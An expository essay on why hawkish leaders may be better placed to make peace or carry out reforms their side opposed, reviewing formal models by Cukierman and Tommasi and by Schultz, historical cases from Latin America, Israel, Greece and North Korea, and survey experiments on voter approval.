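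Each step the hawks take towards the doves brings them one step closer to where the middle voter was. It also persuades the middle voter to move 2*θ* steps in the dovish direction. Cukierman and Tommasi call the first the Hotelling effect, after the economist Harold Hotelling, and the second the expectation effect. The hawks gain on balance only if 2*θ* is less than 1, meaning that *ε* varies more than *γ*.

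In the election model, the hawk gains votes when voters attribute his peace offer mostly to a change in his party, and he gains less the more they attribute it to changes in the world. This is surprising if voters support him because he has convinced them about the foreign rival. The model is therefore close to Schultz's competing theory, in which a hawk who offers peace benefits by looking moderate.

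Cukierman and Tommasi work out which party is likelier to carry out a policy by multiplying each incumbent's chance of proposing it by its chance of then winning. Doves still carry out most moderately dovish policies. Under some conditions, however, hawks carry out most very dovish policies, and beyond a certain point all of them, because a dove who proposed one would be sure to lose. Hawks propose such policies even more rarely than doves do, so this reversal appears only where a dove's electoral chances are very poor. It is more likely if the parties are fairly close together, badly want office and have a good idea of where the middle voter stands. It is also rare, because circumstances seldom warrant an extreme policy.

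### The same argument in a referendum

In the referendum model, voters accept or reject a policy without having to choose a party, and a hawk who recommends peace succeeds because they believe him. With probability *p* a dovish policy is best for voters, with the same probability a hawkish one is, and otherwise the status quo is. The leader knows which is best. He also has a leaning, strong enough that he follows it when the status quo is best for voters, but not when the opposite policy is.

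A hawk of this sort proposes peace only when it is warranted. Voters know this, so they are certain that his proposal is warranted and accept it. A dove also proposes peace in ordinary times, so when she proposes it, voters put the chance that it is warranted at *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.2, that chance is 25 per cent, and they refuse. If *p* were above one third, they would accept the proposal from either leader, and a hawk would not be needed. If the hawk's leaning were too strong for the evidence to overcome, he would never propose peace at all.

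Cukierman and Tommasi conclude that credibility depends on the pairing of a politician with a policy, so a hawk who can persuade voters to accept peace would struggle to persuade them to rearm. Their argument doesn't require a literal vote, since in their view the public can withhold approval in many ways, from a binding referendum to an assassination. Their foreign policy examples are two leaders who traded land for peace, Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, and, "stretching the application", Richard Nixon. The caveat is surprising because Nixon is in the paper's title, but it is reasonable because he gave up no territory and put nothing to a vote.

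### Market reforms from the left

Most of the evidence in Cukierman and Tommasi comes from economic policy in Latin America, where left-wing and populist presidents carried out reforms that their parties had always opposed. In the economic version of the model, the leader learns that redistribution is doing more damage than middle-class voters realise. A left-wing leader can convince them of this because he wouldn't cut redistribution unless he had to.

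Argentina offers the closest thing to a comparison. President Raúl Alfonsín, from a centrist party, tried to privatise state companies and stabilise the economy in the 1980s. He had little success, and trade unions linked to the populist Peronist party were among his fiercest opponents. Carlos Menem, a Peronist, then did both on a much larger scale and kept his voters. In Bolivia, Víctor Paz Estenssoro, who had presided over inflationary spending in an earlier term, overcame union opposition to a strict stabilisation plan in 1985. Fernando Collor won in Brazil as the centre-right candidate, promised to liberalise the economy and achieved little.

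The "wrong" party succeeded in these cases, but that doesn't show that voters believed it. Menem took office during hyperinflation, so Argentines hardly needed a signal that something had to change. The Peronist unions may also have opposed him less because he was a Peronist. Peru fits the election model badly, because voters did not elect Alberto Fujimori on the programme he carried out. He won in 1990 with votes from the left, against the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, whom many voters saw as the candidate of the rich and the International Monetary Fund. He then adopted tough market reforms. Inflation fell from 7,650 per cent in 1990 to 57 per cent in 1992, and he became very popular. If voters came to approve of the reforms, it may have been because they worked.

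Cukierman and Tommasi also cite a comparison by John Williamson and Stephan Haggard, who classified only 3 of 13 governments that carried out market reforms as right-wing. Two of those three were military dictatorships, in Chile and South Korea. The count alone does not show that the left had an advantage, because we don't know how many right-wing governments tried and failed, or never tried. Cukierman and Tommasi mention Margaret Thatcher as a counterexample, a right-wing leader who privatised British industry and won three elections.

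### Facts, values and silent opponents

In *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, Cowen and Sutter (1998) distinguish political disputes about information, which would end if everyone knew the facts, from disputes about values, which evidence can't settle. In their model, politicians know which kind of dispute they are dealing with, but voters don't. When a left-wing president adopts a left-wing policy, right-wing voters can't tell whether the facts support it or he is just imposing his values. When a right-wing president adopts the same policy, they can rule out that he is imposing his values. The argument works if voters judge the policy in retrospect.

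In Cukierman and Tommasi's models, everyone would respond to the facts in the same way, and voters are unsure only about what they are. In Cowen and Sutter's model, voters don't know whether the facts should matter to them. This model fits the opening to China quite well, because Americans disagreed about both whether Beijing was dangerous and whether a decent country should deal with Mao at all. Nixon's support could suggest to conservatives that the question was a practical one, but it could not show that someone who objected to Mao on principle was mistaken.

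In *Candidate selection in an “only Nixon can go to China” world* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Cowen adds the example of Gerhard Schröder, the Social Democratic chancellor who reformed Germany's labour market. Cowen accepts that the effect doesn't always occur, since Mao did not deregulate the Chinese economy, although Deng Xiaoping, who did, had also once been a hardliner.

A blog post on Econlib argues that Cowen and Sutter's model is too optimistic, because everything in it happens for a good reason. If one party favours a foolish policy and proposes it, the other party attacks it and it fails. The policy has its best chance when the party that would normally attack it proposes it instead. It then passes because nobody is left to object, and voters have learned nothing about whether it is any good.

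This could explain much of what happened in 1971, when leading Democrats could hardly attack a policy they had been asking for. The Americans who approved of the trip but worried that the Chinese would trap Nixon were evidently not relying on his judgement. Goldfien cites several experiments and case studies in which hawks won more support for cooperation than doves did, but voters can support a policy more without believing it is safer.

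### If the hawk can change his mind after the election

Cukierman and Tommasi assume that the incumbent must carry out its proposal if it wins the election. They argue that a party in office would find it harder to abandon its platform than a challenger would. Without this assumption, voters could learn from the hawk that peace is safe and then elect the dove to make it. News about the rival would give voters no reason to prefer the hawk, because it shifts the policies preferred by the middle voter and both parties by the same amount. Voters would also have to worry that the hawk would return to hawkish policies once re-elected.

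Giving back territory binds a leader more firmly than a campaign promise does. Nixon's opening to China fell between the two. By the November 1972 election, voters could judge his visit, which had already taken place, but they could not hold him to what he had privately told Zhou about recognising Beijing in a second term. The referendum model avoids this problem because voters decide on the policy itself.

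Requiring both parties to keep their promises would not necessarily keep voters well informed. Martinelli and Matsui (1998), in *Policy Reversals*, model elections in which both parties know which policy is best for voters and must keep their promises. Voters can work out the best policy by comparing the two platforms in some of the model's equilibria but not in others.

### How a hawk's reputation wears out

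Kreps and colleagues warned that "hawk" would lose its meaning if hawks kept offering peace. To illustrate this with numbers, suppose that in the earlier example voters are only 80 per cent sure that the leader is a hawk and think he may secretly be a dove. He proposes peace with three rivals in turn, and voters hear each new proposal before they know whether the previous agreement has held.

After the leader's first proposal, voters put the chance that the deal is safe at 71 per cent, and the chance that he is a hawk at only 55 per cent. After the second, those figures fall to 61 and 28 per cent. After the third, they put the chance that the deal is safe at 55 per cent, hardly more than if an open dove had proposed it. By then he has lost his reputation as a hawk, even if every deal was sound.

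Candidates could also exploit the effect if voters came to expect it. A voter who wanted peace would support the hawk, and an ambitious dove would spend years sounding hawkish to be believed later. A hawkish record would then be weaker evidence that a leader was reluctant to make peace.

Scholars don't always agree on who is a hawk. Cukierman and Tommasi count Sadat as one because he had gone to war with Israel, while Goldfien counts him as a dove. If scholars disagree years later, knowing what he did, his own public can't have found it easy to judge him at the time.

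### If voters suspect another motive

A hawk may have reasons for making peace that are unrelated to whether peace is safe. Nixon went to Beijing in an election year, when he also had reason to draw attention away from an unpopular war.

Suppose voters think there is a 20 per cent chance that the hawk has a private motive of this kind and would propose peace whether it was safe or not. Otherwise, he behaves as in the original example. After his proposal, their belief that peace is safe is about 63 per cent, down from 87 per cent in the original example. If they put the chance of a private motive at about 42 per cent, they believe him no more than they believe the dove, assuming they don't suspect her of one too.

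The more a hawk gains politically by offering peace, the less voters can learn about the rival from his offer. Some admirers of Nixon say both that the trip to China was a brilliant move for his re-election and that his support for it proved it was safe, but the first claim weakens the second.

A leader might overcome the suspicion by doing something that nobody with a private motive would do. Rodrik's *Promises, Promises* analyses a government that has begun economic reforms but can't convince investors that it means to continue, because a government that only wanted foreign aid might start the same reforms. The sincere government may have to go much further than it would otherwise choose. Similarly, a hawk would accept terms that lost him votes, giving up some of the political advantage that made people suspicious.

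### Voters who already know, or already agree

Voters learn nothing from a hawk's proposal if they already know whether the rival will keep its word. In the example, suppose inspectors had publicly reported that the rival was complying, and voters were already 90 per cent sure that peace was safe. A hawk's proposal would raise this to 99 per cent and a dove's to 93 per cent, so the gap would shrink from 36 percentage points to about 5.

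Goldfien uses this reasoning to argue that hawks have no special advantage in dictatorships where senior officials can remove the leader. These officials usually know roughly as much about foreign affairs as he does, and he often depends on them for information. Members of the American Congress can also provide information that others lack. Kreps and colleagues include in their model a legislator who specialises in defence, has the president's information and would never support a treaty that the rival was going to break. Once this specialist endorses a treaty, other legislators no longer need to rely on the president's reputation.

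The hawk's word makes a difference only when voters start out neither too doubtful nor too confident that peace is safe. If they need to be 75 per cent sure, the hawk in the example can persuade them as long as they start at 23 per cent or more, while the dove needs them to start at about 65 per cent. Neither leader can make peace if voters start below that range, and either can if they start above it. Most Americans already wanted friendlier relations with China before Nixon announced his trip. They didn't necessarily think such relations were safe, but they may not have needed much persuading by a hawk.

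## Which leaders take the first step, and whether the peace lasts

In Cukierman and Tommasi's models, only politicians and voters at home make choices, and the foreign rival is simply either safe to deal with or not. A real rival can see who holds office in the other country, and it may behave well for a while to keep a convenient opponent in power. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, lets the rival make choices too. He asks which leader will risk cooperating with a distrusted adversary, whether the adversary will respond in kind, and what happens to the cooperation after an election. He finds that doves get the better response at first, but mutual cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it.

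Voters in Schultz's model use a hawk's offer to work out what sort of hawk they have elected, rather than whether peace is a good idea, as in Cukierman and Tommasi's model.

### Two parties and three kinds of leader

Two states deal with each other over two periods. In each period, each state either cooperates or defects, and defecting can mean anything from keeping up an embargo to breaking an agreement. One of the states holds an election between the periods, and its voters choose between a hawkish party and a dovish one after seeing how the first period went. A leader's payoff in each period is:

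- *r* if both states cooperate
- *t* + *h* if he defects while the other side cooperates, which means he exploits it
- *w* + *h* if both defect, which is mutual conflict
- 0 if he cooperates and the other side exploits him

The bonus *h* measures hawkishness. A leader with a high *h* gets something out of confrontation itself, and a leader with a negative *h* dislikes it even when it works. With *r* = 10, *t* = 6 and *w* = 2, and three invented values of *h*, the payoffs are:

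| Outcome | Soft-liner (*h* = −8) | Moderate (*h* = 0) | Hard-liner (*h* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The leader exploits the other side | −2 | 6 | 12 |
| Both defect | −6 | 2 | 8 |
| The other side exploits the leader | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate does best by doing whatever he expects the other side to do. A hard-liner would exploit a cooperating rival, since he values that outcome at 12 and mutual cooperation at 10, although he too prefers peace to mutual conflict. A soft-liner dislikes conflict so much that she would rather let the rival exploit her than fight.

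The dovish party contains moderates and soft-liners, and the hawkish party contains moderates and hard-liners. Everyone knows a leader's party, but only the leader knows his own *h*. A moderate dove and a moderate hawk want the same thing, and differ only in that others may suspect the dove of being a soft-liner and the hawk of being a hard-liner. The rival may be a moderate or a hard-liner, and nobody in the other country knows which.

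### When a hard-line rival cooperates

In a two-period model, the elected leader moves first before the election and the rival moves first after it. In that second period, when neither side has a reputation left to protect, a moderate leader copies the rival's move, a soft-liner cooperates whatever the rival does, and a hard-liner always defects.

Suppose a hard-line rival, with a bonus of 6, faces a dove in the second period. If the rival cooperates, she does too, and it gets 10. If it defects, it gets 8 if the dove is a moderate, who hits back, and 12 if she is a soft-liner, who doesn't. If *p* is the chance that she is a moderate, defecting is worth 8*p* + 12(1 − *p*) on average, which is at most 10 when *p* is at least 0.5. The rival therefore cooperates with a dove only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that she would hit back.

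A hawk always answers defection with defection, so the same rival is sure of a payoff of 8 if it defects against him. If it cooperates, it gets 10 from a moderate hawk and nothing from a hard-liner, so it cooperates only if the chance that the hawk is moderate is at least 0.8.

A dove has to convince the rival that she would fight back, while a hawk has to convince it that he wouldn't attack unprovoked. A peace offer before the election helps the hawk do this but makes the dove's task harder.

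### Who makes the offer

Suppose there is only a 30 per cent chance that the rival is moderate. People initially think a hawk is equally likely to be a hard-liner or a moderate, and that a dove has a 60 per cent chance of being moderate. Suppose also, for now, that leaders care only about the outcome, whether or not they are still in office.

If a moderate hawk offers to cooperate, a moderate rival accepts and a hard-line one exploits him. The hard-liner gains 2 points by doing so and loses nothing later. Making the offer earns the hawk 3 points on average in the first period, compared with 2 for continued conflict. He gains more after the election, because everyone then knows he is moderate and even a hard-line rival cooperates with him. His total over the two periods is 13. If he makes no offer, people take him for a hard-liner, and he gets 4 over the two periods if he stays in power and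 at most 12 if voters replace him with a dove.

A hard-line hawk could make the same offer as a bluff and then exploit the rival, for a total of 15 points, but he gets at least 16 by staying hostile. So a hawk's offer is good evidence that he is moderate. If a hard-liner valued staying in office at more than a few points, however, he would bluff too, and the offer would be weaker evidence.

A hard-line rival treats a dove differently. If it exploits her straight away, it gets a payoff of 12, but the voters replace her with a hawk and it gets 8 from the conflict that follows. If it cooperates and she wins the election, it gets 10 and then 12 by exploiting her afterwards. It therefore has a reason to cooperate until she wins.

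Voters know that hard-line rivals may behave well before elections. They have moderate preferences, and they will keep a soft-line dove only if they are at least 50 per cent sure that the rival is moderate. If every hard-line rival cooperated before elections, voters could not tell from cooperation whether a rival was moderate, and they would choose the hawk. With these numbers, in equilibrium, hard-line rivals cooperate three times in seven, and voters re-elect the dove half the time when the rival has cooperated.

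A moderate dove who made an offer would look like a soft-liner, and she could expect about 10 points over the two periods, on average across the rival's possible responses. If she holds firm instead, she gets 2 points before the election, everyone concludes that she is moderate, and both kinds of rival cooperate with her afterwards. That gives her a total of 12, so she waits. A soft-line dove does make the offer, because she dislikes conflict so much. But she gains less than one point by making it, so almost any desire to stay in office would lead her to hide that she is a soft-liner.

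Schultz concludes that when trust is low but continued conflict is hard to bear, a moderate hawk is the leader most likely to begin cooperation. Both conditions matter. If conflict is easier to bear, so that *w* is 5 instead of 2, a hard-line rival gets 11 from mutual conflict and won't cooperate with anyone after the election. A hawk gains nothing from such a rival by proving that he is moderate. His offer is worth 3 points in the first period, against 5 for carrying on as before, and the little he might gain later from a moderate rival doesn't make up the difference. Only the soft-line dove might still start, and a hard-line rival exploits her immediately. If trust were higher, so that the rival was more likely than not to be moderate, moderates in either party, not just the hawkish one, would make the offer.

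Crean suspects that Nixon, despite his reputation as a hawk, would not have gone to China had he been president in the early 1960s. The losses from conflict could also explain this, since the United States had not yet sent half a million troops to Vietnam and come to regret it.

### Quick responses and lasting ones

If 200 moderate hawks and 200 soft-line doves each made an offer in the costly version of the example, the average results would be:

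| Result | Hawks' offers | Doves' offers |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cooperates before the election | 60 | 120 |
| The rival that cooperates is a moderate | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation survives the election | 60 | 45 |

The doves get twice as many favourable responses as the hawks, but half of these come from hard-line rivals who cooperate only until the election. Of the 120 periods of cooperation that doves begin, 30 end when a hard-line rival exploits a re-elected dove. Another 30 end because a hawk has replaced the dove and faces a hard-line rival, and 15 more end because the new hawk is a hard-liner and exploits a moderate rival. Cooperation begun by a hawk doesn't end in any of these ways, because only moderate rivals respond to him and, if he loses the election, the dove who replaces him is happy to continue.

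The hawks end up with 60 lasting agreements and the doves with 45, which is not a huge difference. The doves look much worse because they also have 75 conspicuous collapses, while the hawks' failures happened immediately and were less noticeable.

The 140 hard-line rivals that exploited a hawk before the election all cooperate afterwards, because they now know that he responds in kind. This result is hard to believe, because a real politician whom a rival had just humiliated in front of the voters might be less forgiving, or might have been voted out of office.

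### Caillaux, Barak, Venizelos and North Korea

Schultz illustrates the model with several cases, which fit it unevenly. Joseph Caillaux became prime minister of France in June 1911 and favoured an accommodation with Germany. When a German gunboat appeared off Agadir, in Morocco, he negotiated through private contacts without the knowledge of his own foreign ministry. That November Germany accepted French control of Morocco in exchange for part of the French Congo. Caillaux, a dove, had received a favourable response, but he was out of office by mid-January. His successor, Raymond Poincaré, took a harder line towards Germany, and the two countries were at war in 1914. But Poincaré's government saw the agreement through the French Senate, and France kept Morocco. The broader reconciliation that Caillaux had wanted failed, though the war began in the Balkans for reasons that had little to do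 with him.

Ehud Barak, of Israel's Labor Party, is the clearest example of a dove whose peace offer failed. He won the 1999 election promising peace, and at Camp David in July 2000 he offered the Palestinians more than any previous Israeli prime minister had. The talks failed, and a Palestinian uprising began that September. In February 2001 he lost to Ariel Sharon, the leader of the right, by about 62 per cent to 38. Palestinian negotiators have never accepted that they simply turned down a generous offer, but most Israelis believed they had, and only that belief mattered to the election.

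Eleftherios Venizelos is the hawk among the four. As prime minister of Greece in 1919, he sent an army into Anatolia to take territory from Turkey. Greece lost the war under his opponents, and more than a million refugees fled to the country. Venizelos later returned to office, and in 1930 he went to Ankara and signed a treaty of friendship with Turkey. He had lost power by 1933, and his opponents' government signed another pact with Turkey that September. Relations stayed good until the quarrel over Cyprus in the 1950s. The peace outlasted a change of government, as Schultz's model predicts for a peace begun by a hawk.

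The settlement with Turkey still hurt Venizelos politically. The refugees had been among his most loyal voters, but he gave up their claims to the property they had left behind, and many never forgave him. They had no reason to doubt that he was a hawk or that the treaty was safe. They wanted their property, so no signal about Turkey's intentions could have won them over.

The fourth case is the agreement that Bill Clinton's administration made with North Korea in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised fuel oil and two nuclear reactors less suited to making weapons. Republicans won control of Congress the next month and were reluctant to pay for any of it. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the fuel shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced that it was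 leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In Schultz's model, a dove's peace can fail because the rival was a hard-liner all along or because a hawk takes office. Both happened in the North Korean case, and people still disagree about which ended the agreement. The two causes may not be separate, since a rival that expects a hawk to win the next election has good reason to prepare for one. The freeze held for eight years, longer than many peace agreements last.

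### Agreements that later leaders reversed

Cases chosen to illustrate a theory can't test it very well. These are some others:

| Agreement | Leader who made it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany's treaties with Moscow, Warsaw and East Germany, 1970–72 | Willy Brandt, a dove | The conservatives kept them after returning to power in 1982 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nixon, a hawk | George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 |
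| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Reagan, a hawk | Donald Trump withdrew in 2019 |
| Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, 1999 | Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a hawk | Fighting broke out within three months |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Barack Obama, a dove | Trump withdrew in 2018 |
| Diplomatic relations with Cuba, 2015 | Obama, a dove | Trump restored many restrictions, but the embassies stayed open |

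The American cases appear to support Schultz. The two treaties signed by hawks, Nixon and Reagan, lasted about thirty years each, while Obama's agreement with Iran lasted three. But the Senate had approved the treaties and not the deals with Iran or North Korea, which made those deals easier to drop. This legal difference may explain how long the agreements lasted better than the presidents' reputations do. However, Obama could not have won two-thirds of the Senate for the Iran deal, so perhaps its legal form was itself a result of his being a dove.

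Republican presidents withdrew from all three of the agreements that the United States left, including the two that Republicans had made. Hawks who make peace can protect it from the other party, since doves don't want to undo it, but not from a more hawkish successor in their own party. Schultz's model has only two periods, so it covers the next government but not one thirty years later.

Brandt's treaties are the strongest case against the durability claim. The Christian Democrats attacked them fiercely, and most of their members abstained when parliament approved the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1972. When Helmut Kohl took office ten years later, voters had got used to the treaties, and he left them alone. In the model, a moderate hawk who succeeds a dove also keeps cooperating if the rival has been sincere, which accounts for 15 of the 120 periods of cooperation begun by doves.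 Brandt's case therefore doesn't refute the model, but it does show that a dove's successor won't necessarily undo the dove's agreements.

Vajpayee led India's Hindu nationalist party and had ordered nuclear tests in 1998. In February 1999 he took a bus to Lahore to sign a declaration with Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. Pakistani troops were already moving into positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and by May the two countries were fighting over them. A hawk's peace offer had failed within months. Vajpayee won the general election that autumn. He invited Pakistan's new military ruler to talks in 2001, and in 2003 the two armies agreed a ceasefire along the line, which largely held for several years under the Congress government that succeeded him. This sequence is close to the model's result that seemed hardest to believe, in which a rival exploits a hawk and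 later cooperates with him, although India's victory in the fighting also helped bring about the cooperation.

### Telling a moderate hawk from any other kind

Schultz's prediction is about moderate hawks, but nobody can observe how hawkish a leader is (*h*). If commentators call a hawk moderate only after he has made peace, the prediction can't be proved wrong. To test it, somebody has to judge how hawkish the leader is beforehand.

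Good Authority, a politics site written largely by political scientists, did so in 2018, when Trump was preparing to meet Kim Jong Un of North Korea. It doubted that Trump was moderate or credible enough to play Nixon's role, given his threats of "fire and fury" and his withdrawal from the Iran deal. It also doubted that he would gain much at home, because large and lasting rises in a president's popularity usually require support from the other party, and few Democrats were likely to rally to him. Trump met Kim three times but reached no lasting agreement. One would expect that result if Trump was not a moderate hawk, but also if North Korea was never going to give up its weapons for any president, as the earlier failure of Clinton's agreement suggests.

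### The price of an offer that the rival ignores

Barak's defeat fits a wider pattern. In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) found strong evidence that leaders who cooperate with a rival and get nothing back are more likely to lose office than leaders who take a harder line. He used data from 1950 to 1990 and event history analysis, which follows leaders through their time in office and estimates what makes them more likely to lose it at any given point. He infers that politicians have a domestic incentive to keep rivalries going.

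Colaresi counts any leader who makes an unreciprocated offer to a rival as a dove, whatever his party or reputation. By that definition, Vajpayee was a dove in early 1999. Colaresi compared leaders who made such offers with leaders who didn't, so his finding shows that failed offers are dangerous, but it can't show whether a hawkish reputation reduces the danger. Testing the thesis would require comparing hawks and doves whose offers failed equally badly.

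Selection effects also make the size of the penalty hard to measure. If the leaders most at risk make no offers, the penalty Colaresi detected is smaller than the one an average leader would face. But a leader who is about to lose office may gamble on a dramatic peace initiative. Barak's coalition had already fallen apart when he went to Camp David. Leaders like him would make offers look more dangerous than they are, because many would have lost without making one.

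### Popularity and the decision to stop fighting

Leaders also take a first step towards peace when they give up on a war. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go Now?*, Koch and Sullivan (2010) studied 46 of the 47 military interventions of at least 500 troops that the United States, Britain and France began between 1960 and 2000, leaving out one that lasted less than two days. The intervening country achieved its main political aim in 29 cases and quit without achieving it in 15. For each of the 793 months in their data, they estimated the risk that the government would quit, given the leader's party and his approval rating the month before.

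Falling approval made left-wing leaders more likely to withdraw their troops and right-wing leaders less likely to. A drop of about ten points raised the risk of withdrawal thirteenfold under a left-wing leader and cut it by 52 per cent under a right-wing one. The two were about equally likely to withdraw at approval ratings between 45 and 55 per cent, and above that range the right-wing leader was more likely to.

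Koch and Sullivan argue that an unpopular leader relies on his core supporters. In their account, right-wing voters are more likely to punish a leader for retreating, left-wing voters are more likely to punish him for a long war, and only a popular leader can risk disappointing his base. If they are right, a hawk is freest to make peace when he is doing well in the polls. Putnam's warning about leaders who move to the centre and break up their own coalitions supports the same conclusion. However, Nixon's approval rating was 49 per cent in January 1972, shortly before he went to China, so by this measure he had no special freedom to make the trip.

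The thirteenfold figure is suspect because it comes from a statistical model with 19 explanatory variables and only 15 withdrawals to explain. Koch and Sullivan also report a simpler model that includes only party, approval and the interaction between them. Its coefficients imply that a ten-point fall in approval raises a left-wing leader's risk of quitting by about 80 per cent and lowers a right-wing leader's by about 36 per cent. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, which is the same in both models and held when they left out failed interventions one at a time. The direction also held in separate estimates for each country, though with so few cases none of those results was statistically significant.

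They also found that the risk of quitting an intervention was about three times as high once a different party had replaced the one that started it, although this estimate is imprecise. New governments apparently find it easier to drop their predecessors' wars, just as hawks in Schultz's model may drop a dove's peace. This could have helped Nixon withdraw from the Vietnam War, which two Democratic presidents had built up.

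Quitting an intervention is different from making peace with a rival. A government can withdraw its troops without reaching an agreement, and some of the opponents in these data were not even states. The intervening governments had also chosen to enter all 46 wars. Left-wing and right-wing governments may choose different wars, which could lead them to leave at different times. Koch and Sullivan control for the war's aims, the number of troops, public support at the outset and the leader's approval just before the war began, but they can't control for what a leader privately knew about his chances. They found that leaders who had been popular at the start were more likely to quit, perhaps because their popularity had led them to enter wars they couldn't win.

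### Doves who wait until they are ahead

Popularity seems to matter more to doves than to hawks in openings to a rival. James Kim's 2024 research examines American presidents and the restoration of normal diplomatic relations. According to Goldfien, doves wait for a comfortable lead in the polls because they expect voters to punish leaders who cooperate too much.

This looks like the reverse of what Koch and Sullivan found, which was that left-wing leaders were most likely to quit a war when they were unpopular. But a left-wing leader who ends a war gives her own supporters what they want. If she opens relations with a government that most voters dislike, she may lose voters in the middle, so she needs a lead before taking that risk. A dove can also protect herself by waiting until she has no more elections to fight. Obama announced the opening to Cuba in December 2014, when his approval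 was well below 50 per cent but he could not run for president again.

This waiting hides part of a dove's handicap. A researcher could find that hawks and doves lose office equally often after an opening to a rival and conclude that reputation doesn't matter, even though the doves needed a ten-point lead before acting and the hawks did not. Counting each group's offers wouldn't solve the problem either, because doves may be making fewer offers than they would like while hawks make as many as they want.

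Explanations of why peace lasts are just as hard to test. In Schultz's model, hawks get lasting peace because of how the rival and the voters respond to them, but hawks would have an equally good record if they were only choosier about which rivals they made offers to. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need equally trustworthy rivals that received offers from both hawks and doves, and historians rarely find even two.

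The leader's type and the peace might also share a cause. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, a 2018 article in International Interactions, argues that rivalries end when the coalition of groups backing a leader changes, since some groups lose more from a rivalry than others do. A new coalition could bring in both a new leader and a new policy. It would then be a mistake to credit the leader's reputation for a peace that his backers wanted before they chose him.

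Schultz's model also has an election in only one of the two countries, and Goldfien objects that most theories of hawks and doves overlook leaders whom voters can't remove. Most major rivalries include at least one. He argues that such a leader is free to take bold first steps if he is a dove, and that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did at least as much as Reagan to end the Cold War. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, but he kept the moratorium going for a year and a half. An elected dove who did that would have run the risk that Colaresi measured. Gorbachev had to worry about generals and party officials, but not voters. In December 1988 he announced at the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men, without asking for anything in return.

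## Experiments and polls on how voters judge hawks and doves

In Cukierman and Tommasi's referendum model, voters learn from a hawk's peace offer that peace is safe, so they accept it. In Schultz's model, they learn that the hawk is more moderate than they feared. Historical cases can't easily show which model is right, or even whether voters prefer the hawk, because no hawk and dove have ever made the same offer to the same rival in the same circumstances. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving each person, at random, one of several versions of a short story about an invented president. If the groups are large, they are alike on average except in what they read, so a difference in their answers should come from the difference in the stories.

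### Approval of Carter and Reagan

Lee Sigelman and Carol Sigelman published an early article on "out-of-character" presidential actions in 1986. *The Gendered Peace Premium* (Blair and Schwartz 2021) cites it for the idea that people judging a policy consider both the leader's leanings and the circumstances he faces.

*The United States, the Soviet Union, and the Politics of Opposites* (Nincic 1988) analysed public approval of Jimmy Carter's and Ronald Reagan's policies towards the Soviet Union. Nincic argued that Americans usually want a mixture of toughness and conciliation, and worry most about whichever they think the government is neglecting. They therefore tend to want conciliation from a hawkish administration and toughness from a dovish one.

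Under this explanation, voters don't need to learn anything from a hawk's offer. Someone who thinks Reagan has bought enough missiles can welcome a summit without deciding whether Moscow is trustworthy or Reagan is secretly a moderate. The hawk's advantage would also be temporary, because after a few years of summits the same person would start to worry about weakness.

Two presidents are a small sample, and the Soviet Union changed as well. Carter became much tougher after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Reagan became more conciliatory around the time Gorbachev came to power. Voters could have been reacting to events in Moscow and Kabul, and might have wanted the same changes from any president.

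### President Richards in the Arctic

The best-known experiment is by Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. In April and May 2017, they asked a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens to read about a President Richards, who is in office in 2027, when relations with China are very tense. Some respondents read that Richards had a reputation as a hawk, and others as a dove. Mattes and Weeks also varied his party at random. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half that he had changed nothing. All of them said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

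Blair and Schwartz repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with very similar wording. In their version, China's military is as strong as America's, each country has thousands of troops in the Arctic, and a conciliatory Richards withdraws a third of the American troops. The hawkish Richards is known for saying peace depends on being "ready for war", and the dovish one for saying it depends on behaving peacefully. Both pairs of researchers set the story in the Arctic so that respondents wouldn't think about abandoning an ally, as they might if it concerned Taiwan. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the issue of Taiwan, which was the part of the opening to China that Nixon found hardest to defend.

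Mattes and Weeks (2018) summarised their results for general readers shortly before Donald Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong Un. Compared with changing nothing, the peace gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and disapproval of the hawk by 12. They call the difference, 23 points, the hawk's advantage. Because they compare each president with himself, a general preference for hawks over doves doesn't affect this figure.

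The result supports the claim that a hawk loses less support than a dove for making peace, but not the claim that he gains support by offering it, since even the hawk would have been more popular if he had left the troops where they were. Richards's offer was unusually risky, though, because he withdrew forces without getting anything in return. Nixon only went on a visit, and about two-thirds of Americans approved of it.

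A hawk can have a 23-point advantage and still be no more popular than a dove when both make peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of people disapprove of a hawk who keeps the troops in place and 42 per cent disapprove of one who makes peace, while for a dove the figures are 7 and 42 per cent. Making peace raises disapproval by 12 points for the hawk and 35 for the dove, so the hawk has a 23-point advantage even though the two peacemakers are equally unpopular. All of the advantage comes from the dove's low disapproval when she keeps the troops in place, because acting against type impresses people. This dove would have good reason not to make peace, but she would be no worse off than the hawk if she did.

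In an experiment with 2,141 respondents, Blair and Schwartz found a hawk's advantage of 12.8 points, little more than half the original figure. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error is about 11 points either way for the first estimate and about 8 for the second, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the advantage exists, at least when respondents know exactly what sort of president they have, but weaker evidence of how large it is.

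### After the rival responds

Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted and asked about Richards again. When China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost significantly more. When China reciprocated, respondents rewarded the hawk for the gesture but still penalised the dove. The hawk's gain was the only case in the experiment in which making peace made Richards more popular. A hawk can apparently gain from a peace that works, but he first has to get through the period when no one knows whether it will.

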